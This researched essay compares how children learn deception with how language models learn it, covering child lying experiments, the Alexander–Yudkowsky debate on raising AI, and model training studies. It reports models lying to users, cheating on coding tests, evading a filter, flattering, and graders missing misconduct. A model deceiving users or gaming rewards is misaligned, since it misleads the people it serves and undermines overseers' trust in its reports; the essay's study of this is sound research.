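Young children may also find it easier to be honest when they have no time to think. In *Stable intuition and the rise of deliberative prosociality in childhood* (Margoni, Nava and colleagues, 2026), 537 Italian-speaking children aged 3 to 10 made choices about sharing, cooperating and lying. Some had to answer within ten seconds, and the others had to wait at least that long. In the lying game, a child who lied about which team she was on got three sweets and her partner got one. Telling the truth reversed the split. Among the three-year-olds, quick answers were more generous, cooperative and honest overall than delayed ones. Delayed answers became more so with age, and by nine or ten the two groups did not differ significantly.

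Models show a faint parallel. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* reports that prompting models to reason step by step made some of them more deceptive in Hagendorff's scenarios. But Margoni and colleagues combined honesty, generosity and cooperation in a single score, so it is unclear how much of their result is about lying.

### Hai||om children and their rivals

What counts as a gain also depends on where a child lives. *Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests* (Stengelin, Hepach and Haun, 2020) reports a study of 64 children aged four to eight in a village of about 800 people in northern Namibia. The Hai||om lived by hunting and gathering until recently, and they expect people to share what they have when asked.

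Each child played with another child they knew well. One child saw which of two plastic balls held a sweet and laid a stick on a plate as a hint. The other then chose a ball in private. Some pairs won or lost together, while in others only one child could win. Rivals were more likely than partners to ignore a hint, but not significantly more likely to give a false one. In earlier studies, preschool children from Western cities had mistrusted and deceived their rivals at similarly high rates.

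The Hai||om children must have understood deception to some extent, since they expected it from their rivals. Perhaps lying gained them little because they would have had to share the sweet anyway. They were also playing against friends and classmates, whereas the earlier studies had used unfamiliar adults or puppets. And each child gave only two hints and found out the results afterwards, so they had almost no chance to learn from reward. The experiment can't show which of these explanations is right.

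If sharing is the reason, the reward offered in the game was worth little to the children. Developers don't have this problem in reinforcement learning, because the score changes the model's weights whether or not anything in the model values it.

### Differences in how they learn

| | Children | Models | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What comes first | Rewards, before any understanding of minds | Text about every kind of lie, before the first score | A model has less to discover |
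| Attempts | 100 rounds in the ten-day hiding game | 12,800 opening situations for the booking assistant | Training can pick out very rare lies |
| Other people | The same family and classmates for years | Often a stranger in each conversation | A lie that comes out later may cost the model nothing |
| Reluctance to lie | Guilt, reputation and a dislike of lying | Habits from earlier training | New rewards can wear the habits away |
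| Spread of a lesson | One child learns it | Every copy of the model has it | One mistake in training affects all users |

The order of learning may be the most important difference. A baby gets picked up for crying long before she knows that her parents have thoughts. A model's training has no such stage. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, argue that a model absorbs most of its patterns of reasoning during pretraining, along with whatever values its text implies. Reward then mostly selects among things the model can already do. The ages at which children acquire skills therefore don't predict when a model will start to deceive.

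Rare behaviour matters more in models because they can make many more attempts than children. A child who played ten rounds a day would need three and a half years to meet as many situations as the booking assistant had available. The children in He and Qin's study were already lying more after ten draws, when the game ended, whereas a developer can keep training a model until its score stops rising.

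Children have to live with the people they deceive or persuade, while a model may not remember them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants its model to have, notes that Claude can lack lasting memory and that many copies of it can run at once. If a user discovers that a chatbot lied to her last week, she may cancel her subscription, which gives the company a reason to care about honesty. But this affects the model only if the company uses such complaints in training.

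### Whether an AI can be raised like a child

These differences bear on an old proposal to build a machine with a mind like a child's and educate it, rather than imitate an adult's mind directly. *Formal Raising* (2026) traces the proposal to the mathematician Alan Turing, who held that an adult mind comes from its initial state, its education and its other experience. Turing also thought the teacher might not understand what was going on inside the machine, which is still true of language models.

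Aydin and colleagues want to revive the idea by putting good values into the text that a model first learns from. A developer would use existing models to rewrite that text as one narrator's first-person experiences, so that a novel becomes something the narrator is reading today and a lesson on forestry comes from a kind grandfather. Simple ideas would come before difficult ones. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) recommends a style of parenting that starts with strong guidance and gradually hands over decisions. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, in *Presidential Column*, likewise advises researchers who want AI to share human goals to study people who raise children.

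Anthropic already does a little of this. It promises to explain its reasons to Claude and to give Claude more autonomy as trust grows. But it also says the comparison with parents is limited, because it has far more influence over Claude than a parent has over a child, and it has a commercial interest in how Claude turns out.

The main objection is about what the child brings to its upbringing. *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* is a chat between the writer Scott Alexander and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. Alexander describes parents who punish a child for stealing. The child could learn not to steal or only not to get caught, and most children learn, at least partly, not to steal. He asks why an AI wouldn't do the same.

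Yudkowsky answers that punishment works on children because evolution has equipped them to respond to it in particular ways. He compares this to an animal that grows a thicker coat in cold weather. The cold triggers the growth, but the animal needs more inborn machinery than one whose coat is always thick, because it must also detect the cold. Another species might grow no fur at all in the same weather. Likewise, an AI brought up by kind and sensible parents could fail to become kind, because it lacks whatever their kindness triggers in a child.

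Alexander suggests a simpler explanation. A five-year-old steals so clumsily that she gets caught even when she thinks she won't. Her brain learns the rule "never steal" because it works better, and she doesn't reconsider it when she is older and could get away with more. The explanation assumes that the learner is bad at cheating when the punishments begin, but it doesn't require inborn morality.

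Yudkowsky replies that psychology has shown that people have many inborn tendencies. For example, he says people find a logic puzzle easier when it involves catching someone who breaks a social rule than when it involves letters and numbers. This example is weak support, because familiarity might explain the difference. One commenter gave the puzzle to an older language model ten times, and it failed every time. When the commenter reworded the puzzle to be about not touching hot stoves, which has nothing to do with cheating, the model got it right nine times out of ten.

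Alexander's explanation may be right about some children, but it offers little reassurance about models. A model is trained on text describing many ways to cheat before anyone penalises it for cheating, so it may never go through a stage when it always gets caught. If its cheating sometimes succeeds from the start, learning to avoid getting caught earns it a higher score than learning not to cheat.

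Other people in AI safety are more hopeful about the comparison. They argue that parents succeed because they can predict how a child will generalise from a lesson. A mother who pays her daughter for every book she finishes can guess that the girl will choose thin ones, and may decide to read with her instead. Developers would need a similar understanding of how models generalise, but they have an advantage over parents because they write the reward function.

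Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, explains in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* that parents control little of their child's reward. A girl who enjoys defiant thoughts might get a small reward 3,000 times a day, each time she has one. Her parents might praise her a few times a day, sometimes just after she has got away with something, and she may not even like the praise. These figures are only illustrative. A developer can score every answer and be sure that the score will have an effect, but one who sees only the answer can also reward misconduct by mistake.

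Critics of the hopeful view usually reply that how children turn out depends mostly on genes and ordinary surroundings, and has little to do with parents' understanding of children. The Association for Psychological Science's *Myth* reports that identical twins raised apart are about as similar in personality as those raised together. This suggests that sharing a home does little to make people alike.

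The same article warns that such results are easy to misread, because heritability measures how far genes account for the differences between people in a particular population. If every family in a town teaches its children not to steal, the teaching can't explain why some children are more honest than others, even if all of them would steal without it. Twin studies also mostly compare fairly ordinary homes, so adding something a home lacks may still help. The German children who had been offered a mentor were more honest four years after the programme ended. But they were only about twelve, and Byrnes believes parents' influence fades in adulthood.

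If genes account for most of how children develop, someone has to supply the equivalent for an AI. *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations* compares the scientists who design learning methods to evolution, the engineers who train a model to parents in the early years, and its users to the community around a child. One company can fill the first two roles. In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Scott Viteri argues that for a capable enough AI, the training data and procedure matter more than the hardware and architecture. A commenter on that post replied that a rock raised in a loving family just sits there. An environment trains an AI only when someone specifies how events in it turn into rewards.

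Yudkowsky is right that parents' methods may not work on something without a child's responses. But a language model, unlike a rock, has picked up human associations from its training text, and further training can trigger them, sometimes with bad results. Models that learned to cheat on coding tests also behaved worse in unrelated ways, apparently because the text links cheating with bad character. This looks a little like Yudkowsky's example of the animal in the cold, except that the model's response came from human writing instead of genes. A developer can therefore make use of these associations, but can't assume that the model will respond as a child would.

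Nobody has properly tested whether raising a model is better than training it in the usual way. Aydin and colleagues report no experiment. The closest evidence comes from training models on documents about well-behaved AIs, and the effect of those documents mostly faded. Jose and Stastny also cite work by Khursheed and colleagues in which adding such documents to training on conversations about a model's principles brought no improvement. But all of these models were trained on the documents after ordinary pretraining, so the results provide little evidence about a model that learns good values from the start of pretraining, which would be much more expensive to build.

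### How far to trust the matches

Many of the child experiments were small, and the larger surveys relied on parents, whose reports didn't match what children did in the laboratory. Stengelin and colleagues note that research on whom children trust has come almost entirely from Western cities. The deception experiments come from a wider range of places, including many from China, but the Hai||om results show that a pattern that looks universal can be absent in a village.

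In the model experiments, other models often simulated the users, and real people might reward different things. Models also did much of the judging. In one of Jose and Stastny's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both invented the situations and graded the behaviour, so any misconduct it failed to recognise would have gone uncounted. All four models that had read Jose and Stastny's documents before learning to cheat scored worse than all five that hadn't, which would happen by chance once in 126 times. That is good evidence about this model and these tasks, but it can't show whether a different model would react the same way.

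Model results also go out of date. A four-year-old today is probably much like one in 1989, when Lewis published the first peeking game. The small Llama model that learned to lie about bookings dates from 2024, and companies have since changed their models and training. The newest models reportedly cheat much less on complex tasks, so the rates in the table may not apply to them.

Hindsight is a more serious problem. Most of the model results were public before anyone wrote down the predictions in the table, and research on children is varied enough to support several predictions on the same question. For example, the study of the two West African schools suggests that harsh punishment produces better liars, while the plagiarism experiment suggests that a credible threat stops most cheating. Someone who knew that models had learned to evade a filter would naturally pick the schools as the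 comparison, but would have picked the plagiarism experiment if the filter had worked.

Predictions made before an experiment can turn out to be wrong. Stengelin and colleagues registered in advance that children would deceive rivals more than partners, and that this difference would grow with age, but neither happened. Margoni and colleagues began with contrasting predictions from two theories, but dropped them during revision because their experiment couldn't tell the theories apart.

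Several of the matches, including the one on flattery, also add little support because the formula for a trained policy already predicts them. A fairer test is a case where the formula and the evidence from children disagree. Permission is the clearest such case in the table. The formula predicts that a model won't cheat less if cheating still earns points, and the models' behavior matched that prediction rather than the children's behavior.
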